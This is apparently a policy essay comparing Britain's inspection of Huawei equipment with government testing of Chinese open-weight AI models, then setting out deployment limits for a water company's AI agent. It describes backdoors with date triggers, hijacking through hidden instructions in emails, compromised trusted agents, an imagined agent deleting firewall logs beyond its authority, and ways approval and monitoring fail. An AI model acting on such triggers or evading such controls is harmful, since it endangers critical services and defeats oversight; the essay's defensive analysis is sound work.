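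Huawei also gained something from being inspected, even when the results were bad. In April 2019, days after the board's harshest report so far, Huawei (2019) published a response in which its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the report "attests" that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors". The board had not concluded this, and the NCSC had given an opinion only about the defects that the inspectors had found. If a supplier can advertise any inspection as proof that its equipment is safe, a bad report is less of a threat. Evaluators can make this harder by stating in the summary, not only deep in the text, what they did not look for.

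### What published weights change

Access is much easier with open weights, because a developer that has published a model cannot deliver it late or steer inspectors towards a different one.

| | Huawei equipment at Banbury | Closed American model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the product | Huawei supplied code and equipment, sometimes late | The developer decides how much access to give | Anyone can download the weights |
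| Questions about odd behaviour | Staff could ask Huawei's engineers and search its defect records | The developer can answer if it chooses | The developer can answer if it chooses, but has less reason to |
| Repairs | Huawei made them, often under pressure from the NCSC | The developer can change the hosted model for every customer | A later release may fix the fault, but old copies remain in use |

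Testers can do less without a model's weights, as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows. UK AISI and CAISI had to use Moonshot's hosted version and could run only some of their tests. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

They tested the closed American models with the developers' safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. Those safeguards usually run on the developers' own servers, so the companies presumably helped. In CAISI's published assessments, no Chinese developer has offered anything as close to what Banbury had. But this help depends on the developers' goodwill. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), American developers voluntarily agreed under President Biden to share details of their models,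 and in September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The British committee had used almost the same word in 2013 to criticise the Huawei arrangement.

A developer in China doesn't have to give a foreign tester its training data or an explanation. Suppose CAISI found that a harmless phrase made a DeepSeek model write insecure password checks, as happened with a modified copy in the Jane Street contest. An analyst at Banbury who noticed something similar in a base station could have asked the engineers who wrote the code and searched Huawei's records for the same fault. CAISI could only write to DeepSeek, which wouldn't have to reply. CAISI can run far more experiments on the weights than Banbury could on a base station, but it would need the training records to answer some questions about why a model behaves as it does.

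### Getting a model repaired

When the Banbury centre found a serious flaw, it could warn the affected operators privately. An evaluator of an open-weight model usually has no list of users, so it can warn all of them only by publishing the flaw, which also reveals it to attackers. Even if the developer quickly releases a better version, the old one stays on users' computers.

On the other hand, an evaluator needs the developer less. British operators could not rewrite Huawei's software, but anyone with the necessary skills and hardware can fine-tune an open model to correct a fault and, if the licence permits, share the result. A government laboratory could do this for a model that hospitals use. The corrected model would need testing again as a new version, and the laboratory would be doing work that Huawei did at its own expense.

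The remaining leverage comes mostly from paying customers. A bad report can reduce the income of a developer that sells a hosted version or, like Alibaba, asks hosting firms for a share of revenue, but a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing abroad can ignore it.

Excluding a company weakens this leverage. Zhipu is already on the Entity List, so it has little to gain in Washington by co-operating with CAISI. Huawei kept repairing its products after Britain's 2020 decision, but it still had equipment in Britain to maintain. A government that wants a developer to answer questions and fix flaws has to leave it some business to protect. A government that has decided to ban a developer should plan to do without the developer's help.

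### Two institutes and eight models

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News puts this at about an eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, UK AISI, which implies that UK AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the full $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. About as many people worked at Banbury, where they had one supplier to watch, while CAISI is responsible for both American and foreign models.

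A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient, but he withdrew his proposals to raise it to $100 million and to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. According to Roll Call, he conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much money CAISI needed.

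Speed is less of a problem than these budgets suggest. The two governments published their narrow assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, and CAISI published its report on GLM-5.3 the month after that model came out. Results like these can arrive while people are still choosing a model.

However, the seven assessments that the two governments published between September 2025 and September 2026 covered only eight Chinese models, from three developers. DoorDash alone had authorised 25 families of Chinese models. None of the eight came from Alibaba, although its Qwen models are the most widely downloaded Chinese family and Airbnb uses them to answer customers. The testers seem to have picked the models most likely to help an attacker. That makes sense for measuring misuse, but a hospital is more likely to run a small Qwen model than Zhipu's largest.

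More money would not automatically change this. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget but produced only one of the seven reports alone and another jointly. Both institutes also do other work, so their total budgets do not show how much they spend on foreign models. A government that wants better coverage would have to fund it specifically and choose models by how many critical services use them, which is how the Banbury centre chose among Huawei's products.

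### Whether other countries can believe the results

CAISI and UK AISI are government bodies, so no Chinese developer pays their staff, and they avoid the conflict of interest that worried the British committee. A foreign reader has more reason to ask how much the US and UK governments influence them.

CAISI has had an unstable year. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) then relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former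 officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please American technology companies. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right. More money would let the centre run more tests, but extra tests don't help a foreign buyer that suspects officials publish only the convenient results.

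The same article says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The assessment of GLM-5.3 still appeared on 17 September, so the halt was not complete. Publishing reports on Chinese models while withholding those on American ones would damage CAISI's credibility more than publishing nothing, because readers abroad would see only the faults of America's competitors. There is no good evidence yet that CAISI has adopted this policy.

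With Chinese models, the political pressure on an American evaluator would probably be to exaggerate faults. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and also runs the Entity List. The White House says it wants America to keep leading in AI, and the chairmen of two House committees want American models to replace Chinese ones. An Indonesian ministry choosing between a cheap Qwen model and an expensive American one has good reason to ask whether CAISI's advice is also meant to sell American models. The ministry would have the same doubts about a Chinese institute that approved the Qwen model.

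CAISI has so far appeared more independent than its position in government would suggest. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than the closest American model, and that published attack texts failed to hijack GLM-5.2. Findings unwelcome to an evaluator's own side are good evidence of its independence, as they were at Banbury. However, CAISI published both findings by July 2026, before the reported move to the White House, so they are weak evidence of what it would publish now.

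Open weights also reduce how much anyone has to trust CAISI. A laboratory in Jakarta can download GLM-5.2 and run the public ExploitBench to check CAISI's score, but it cannot repeat the hijacking test, HijackEval, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train their models to pass it. CAISI could share its private tests with a few foreign institutes under a confidentiality agreement, or publish them once it has replaced them. Working with UK AISI helps a little, because Britain has fewer leading AI companies to protect and its institute is probably more believable on commercial comparisons. But Britain is an American ally and no more neutral than the United States about the Chinese state.

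Repeating a test can show that a published result is false, but not that other results were withheld. If CAISI tested five Chinese models and published only the two worst results, it could mislead readers about the group even if every published figure were correct. An outside auditor could detect this by comparing the tests CAISI planned with the results it released. The audit should also cover who can enter CAISI's offices and log in to its computers, which Ernst & Young did not check at Banbury.

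## Whether limits on deployment can replace trust in the supplier

Besides having inspectors in Banbury examine Huawei's equipment, British officials limited where operators could put it, how much of it they could use and what it could reach, so that a flaw the inspectors missed would do less damage. The same approach is attractive for AI models because inspectors of weights are likely to miss more. A limit on what a model can do also works the same way whether the danger is a backdoor, a hijacking or an honest mistake.

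### The limits of January 2020

When the government decided in January 2020 to keep Huawei in British networks, it asked the NCSC to tell operators how to use high-risk vendors. The NCSC was certain that attackers would get into some British telecom networks, and it wanted operators to build networks in which a break-in could not spread to the most important functions. It also recommended special limits for high-risk vendors, which were not yet law.

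| Limit on a high-risk vendor | The NCSC's reason |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the core, or in systems that manage, monitor or secure the network | Nobody can manage the risk there |
| At most 35% of newer access networks | This balances the risk from the vendor against the risk of having too few suppliers |
| No second high-risk vendor in the same network | Nobody can manage the risk from two at once |
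| Nothing near certain sites important to national security | No safeguard would be enough there |
| Nothing in government networks or the safety systems of other critical infrastructure | These networks are too sensitive |
| Only vendors with a safety plan that the NCSC designs and oversees | Operators cannot manage a national risk alone |

The government gave nuclear sites and military bases as examples of sensitive locations, according to ISPreview, a British broadband news site.

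For 5G, the 35% cap applied both to an operator's base station sites and to its traffic. Without the traffic limit, an operator could have put Huawei equipment on a third of its masts, all in busy city centres, and still depended on the company for most of its service. The NCSC did not explain why it chose exactly 35%. Under the cap, if every Huawei base station in a 5G network failed on the same day, the equipment that normally carried about two-thirds of the traffic would still work. The NCSC expected 4G networks to have two suppliers with roughly half each, so a failure there could have been worse.

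The British government's communications networks show how a limit on deployment can replace trust in the supplier. In a written statement to Parliament, ministers said GCHQ had confirmed that the design of Britain's public networks had nothing to do with how the government shared classified data. Government networks can run over public lines, even Huawei's, because they have their own security and are designed on the assumption that the public network can't be trusted. But a hostile supplier could still cut the line.

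### How network design made flaws harder to exploit

An attacker who could reach Huawei's equipment might have used some of the flaws inspectors found to shut down part of a network, read customers' traffic or change settings. But the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2020 that most British operators had designed their networks to stop attackers from communicating with equipment that did not need to face the public. A default password on a base station's maintenance connection is little use to an attacker who cannot reach that connection. The board expected this protection to remain critically important for years, because Huawei would not soon fix the underlying engineering problems.

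Some equipment has to accept input from the public, though. The worst flaws of 2019 were in code that read messages from customers' lines, so operators could not simply hide it behind other equipment. An AI agent is similar, because it often has to read text from outsiders to do its job. Network design also does less to stop a supplier whose engineers have a legitimate login.

### The dispute over core and edge

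Australia had also kept high-risk vendors at the edge of its older networks, but the Australian Signals Directorate advised the government to exclude them from 5G altogether. The agency's intelligence and hacking specialists led the work on this advice. Mike Burgess, who headed the agency at the time, said in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner* (2018) that "the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G networks", so a threat anywhere in the network would threaten all of it.

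If a 5G operator moves a core function to a server near a mast, the function is much closer to anyone who controls the base station there. To deal with this, the NCSC defined the core by what it does instead of where it is. Its list of forbidden functions includes the one that forwards subscribers' data in 5G, the cloud systems on which core functions run, and any core function that the industry later adds to the 5G standard. An operator that moved a core function into a cabinet beside a mast would have to keep Huawei equipment out of that cabinet.

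That rule is sensible, but officials have another place to check each time a function moves outwards, and ISPreview expected the rule to be hard to enforce as networks changed. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker from using the radio equipment to switch off the service. Only the 35% cap addressed that danger, by limiting how much an attacker could switch off at once.

The Australians may have overestimated how fast the change was happening. Burgess spoke in 2018 as if the distinction was already collapsing, but in 2025 CISC still described it as "disappearing over time". Britain never found out how well its limits would have worked, because American sanctions led it to abandon the policy within six months.

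### Cutting off the developer

A telecom operator cannot completely cut off its supplier, because it needs updates and repairs. Even the strict British limits let operators use Huawei's management software where Huawei's own equipment needed it. CISC tells operators that outsource part of a network to log everything the contractor does, audit it often and be able to revoke its access. These measures help an operator monitor a supplier that still has access to the network.

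A company that downloads a model's weights can cut off the developer's access by running the model on machines with no internet connection. This is the biggest advantage AI models have over telecom equipment.

A model is harder to isolate when it has to act. In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, including the NCSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system, preferably over a one-way link, so that the system has no permanent connection into the network. That works for a model that only gives advice. An agent that changes settings needs some route into the control network, and an attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to use that route.

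The British list of forbidden functions is even harder to apply to agents. The NCSC let high-risk vendors supply radio equipment but kept them out of the systems that manage a network, so the same rule would bar a high-risk vendor's agent from changing a network's configuration. If regulators applied the list literally to AI, a Chinese model could summarise documents but could not do the work many companies want agents to do. Huawei's equipment could be useful with limited power, but an agent needs the permissions that make it dangerous in order to be useful.

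### A water company's agent

Suppose a water company with 200 pumping stations downloads a Chinese open-weight model to help set pump schedules, water pressure and alarms. The model reads sensor records, maintenance notes and contractors' emails. A date or phrase in this material might trigger a backdoor, and an attacker could hide instructions to the model in an email. The damage from either depends mainly on what the company lets the model do.

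**Offline advice.** At the lowest level, the model runs on an isolated machine and engineers read its recommendations. CISA and its partners see large language models mostly in this role, on a company's business network and possibly working with data exported from the control network. A hidden behaviour could still do harm slowly, for example by recommending slightly too much pressure at a few stations for years, which would wear out the pipes, or by failing to mention signs of tampering in the sensor records. A hijacker could distort recommendations in the same way, but could steal data only if an employee passed it on.

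The company would need evidence that the machine is isolated and that the model files contain no malware. It should also test the model's advice on past cases where the right decision is known. As long as engineers check important advice by other means, the company would not need proof that the weights contain no backdoor, and the model's country of origin would matter little. CISA suggests training engineers to compare the AI system's output with readings from separate sensors and with what they can see and hear.

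**Drafts that a person approves.** At the next level, the model writes the exact change and ordinary software applies it after an engineer approves it. A harmful change, whether it comes from a backdoor or a hijacker, now has to get past the engineer, so it would probably look routine. For example, the model might raise an alarm threshold so that nobody notices a later leak, or add a firewall rule that seems to be for a maintenance contractor.

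Approval protects the company only if the engineer has time to think. If each draft takes six minutes to check, 20 drafts a day take two hours. At 400 drafts a day, checking takes 40 hours, the full working day of five engineers. A company that bought the agent to save labour is unlikely to hire them, so one engineer will probably start approving drafts after a glance. This gets worse after months of good drafts, because checking comes to seem like a waste of time. CISA warns that false alarms from AI systems can overload and distract operators, and that people who rely too heavily on AI may overlook problems it fails to detect.

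The company can measure how well its engineers catch harmful drafts. Over a few months, it could secretly add 60 harmful drafts, as subtle as a real attacker's, to their normal work. If the engineers caught all 60, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of such drafts. It should repeat the test whenever the workload grows.

The engineer also has to see the real change. If the model writes both the change and the explanation, it can describe a dangerous change as harmless, so ordinary software should compare the old and new settings and show the differences. The company must also prevent the agent from altering a draft after approval. The Banbury inspectors faced a larger version of this problem when they tried to match Huawei's source code to its binaries, but here the company controls both approval and installation, so it can solve the problem with a digital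 signature.

A few mistakes by the engineers may be tolerable at this level, because an attacker who fails once may lose the chance to try again. If an engineer rejects a strange firewall rule, staff can search the emails the agent had just read and find the hidden instruction. But this works only if engineers treat a rejected draft as a possible attack instead of deleting it and moving on.

**Reversible changes within fixed limits.** The company could also let the agent act by itself within a narrow range. Ordinary software might let it set each station's pressure between 3 and 4 bar, at most once an hour, and block every other command. A backdoor or a hijacker could then use any combination of the permitted commands, but no others.

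Small, reversible commands could still combine to do irreversible damage. If the agent raised the pressure at some stations while lowering it at their neighbours, and reversed this every hour, the surges might burst old pipes. The company therefore has to limit each of the agent's commands and also their combined effect.

The great advantage of this level is that the company can test the limits without understanding the model. Engineers can ask an expert to take the model's place in a simulation of the water network and do as much damage as possible using only the permitted commands. If the worst result is tolerable, it hardly matters what is hidden in the weights. The company also needs evidence that it can notice harmful changes and undo them quickly, which it can get from regular drills.

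All this works only if the model cannot get past the limits. A capable model might find a flaw in the software that enforces them, a danger shown to be realistic when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The software therefore needs to be small enough for people to review thoroughly, and it should run on a separate machine that the model cannot alter.

At the highest level, the agent can change any setting without supervision, including firewalls and user accounts. A backdoor could shut down the pumps, lock out the staff and delete the records of what happened. Someone who hijacked the agent with a convincing email could do the same. Before allowing this level of access, the company would need strong evidence that the model has no harmful hidden behaviour and that nobody can hijack it. No current test can provide the first, and attackers hijacked all 13 leading models at least once in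 the contest that CAISI helped to analyse.

No model from any country currently meets that standard. A model's origin matters most at the two middle levels, where a developer that understood water networks could plant behaviour that looked routine to a tired engineer or exploited a gap in the limits.

### What official guidance allows

Governments advise critical services to stay near the bottom of this scale. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, including CISA and the NCSC, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. CISA and its partners had already written that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also wanted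 companies to limit AI systems' direct control of physical equipment unless a person is involved.

The water company could follow this advice and still use an agent to make recommendations and draft changes. Letting the agent adjust live pumps, even between 3 and 4 bar, would be hard to reconcile with the advice. The company might instead start by letting it control something less important, such as the schedule for routine pump inspections.

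Much of the guidance concerns permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partners want each agent to have its own identity and only the access its task requires, with temporary credentials for powerful actions. The agent should not be able to expand its own permissions or write to the logs. The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

The agencies illustrate the danger with an imaginary agent that installs security patches and has broad access to a company's files. An employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the employee has no authority to order this. Even an honest model could make this mistake. If the agent had no write access to the logs, the request would fail.

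Logs are also of limited use for monitoring an agent as it works, because it can act faster than people can follow and produce enormous records of its reasoning and actions, much of them repetitive. The water company should therefore have ordinary software raise an alarm when a setting changes unexpectedly, and keep the full logs mainly for finding out afterwards what went wrong.

The agencies also recommend giving an agent more freedom gradually, as the organisation learns how it behaves. This works well for finding accidental flaws, which tend to show up with use, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor. If the trigger were a date in 2028, the agent could work perfectly until then, and the company would have given it the most freedom by the time the backdoor activated. A good record can therefore justify more freedom only within limits that the company has tested.

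ASD's ACSC and its partners do not treat limits on deployment as a complete substitute for trust. They also tell organisations to check that outside components come from trusted sources, but that does not help a company decide whether to trust a particular Chinese developer. All this guidance is general, and CISA says following its principles is voluntary. When Britain allowed Huawei into its networks, the NCSC designed a safety plan specifically for Huawei and oversaw it. A water company that adopts a Chinese model normally has to write its own plan.

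### Agents that trust one another

The Australian argument about 5G also applies well to systems with several agents. ASD's ACSC describes an imaginary company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, gains all of the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent approved them.

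The water company could make a similar mistake without noticing. Suppose its isolated model writes a weekly report, and somebody later sets up a second agent that reads the report and adjusts the pumps. The first model still has no permissions, but a sentence in its report can now change the water pressure. The company would have to treat the first model as if it controlled the pumps too. As with the British definition of the core, the company has to recheck what each part of the system can affect whenever somebody adds a connection.

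Dependence can also build up across a country. If ten water companies used the same model and that model had a backdoor triggered by a date, all ten could fail on the same day, even if each had tested its own limits carefully. A government could apply the idea behind the 35% cap and limit how much of the country's pumping capacity any one model may control. It would have to count fine-tuned and renamed versions as the same model, since they might share a backdoor.

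Using several models would protect less well against hijacking, because the same malicious email can work on models from different developers. Replacing some Qwen models with DeepSeek models would add little protection against Beijing, which can give orders to both developers.

### Planning to do without the model

A limit on deployment gives a company time to react to a problem, but the company also needs an alternative to switch to. In July 2020, the NCSC advised operators using Huawei's managed services, in which Huawei's staff ran parts of an operator's network, to have a plan for leaving those services immediately if necessary. It told operators that could not make such a plan to leave at once.

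The same rule would make sense for agents in critical services. If researchers published the trigger for a backdoor in the water company's model, attackers could start using it within hours. The company could not wait the six months DoorDash thought it might need to replace a model embedded in a larger system. It would have to switch the agent off that day and keep the water running without it.

CISA therefore advises companies to make sure any process that uses AI can go back to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises them to decide in advance how badly an AI system has to perform before they stop using it, and to include ways to bypass or replace it in their emergency plans. For the water company, this means keeping its old pump-scheduling software in working order and training staff to use it. CISA warns that people can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand.

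The company also needs a second model for the longer term, preferably from a developer in another country. It should test this model on the same tasks before an emergency, and keep its own instructions, tools and limits separate from the first model so that it can switch to the second. Switching models is much easier than replacing thousands of base stations, and costs far less if the company plans for it from the start. Once or twice a year, the company could turn off its main model without warning the control room and measure how long the staff take to get back to normal.
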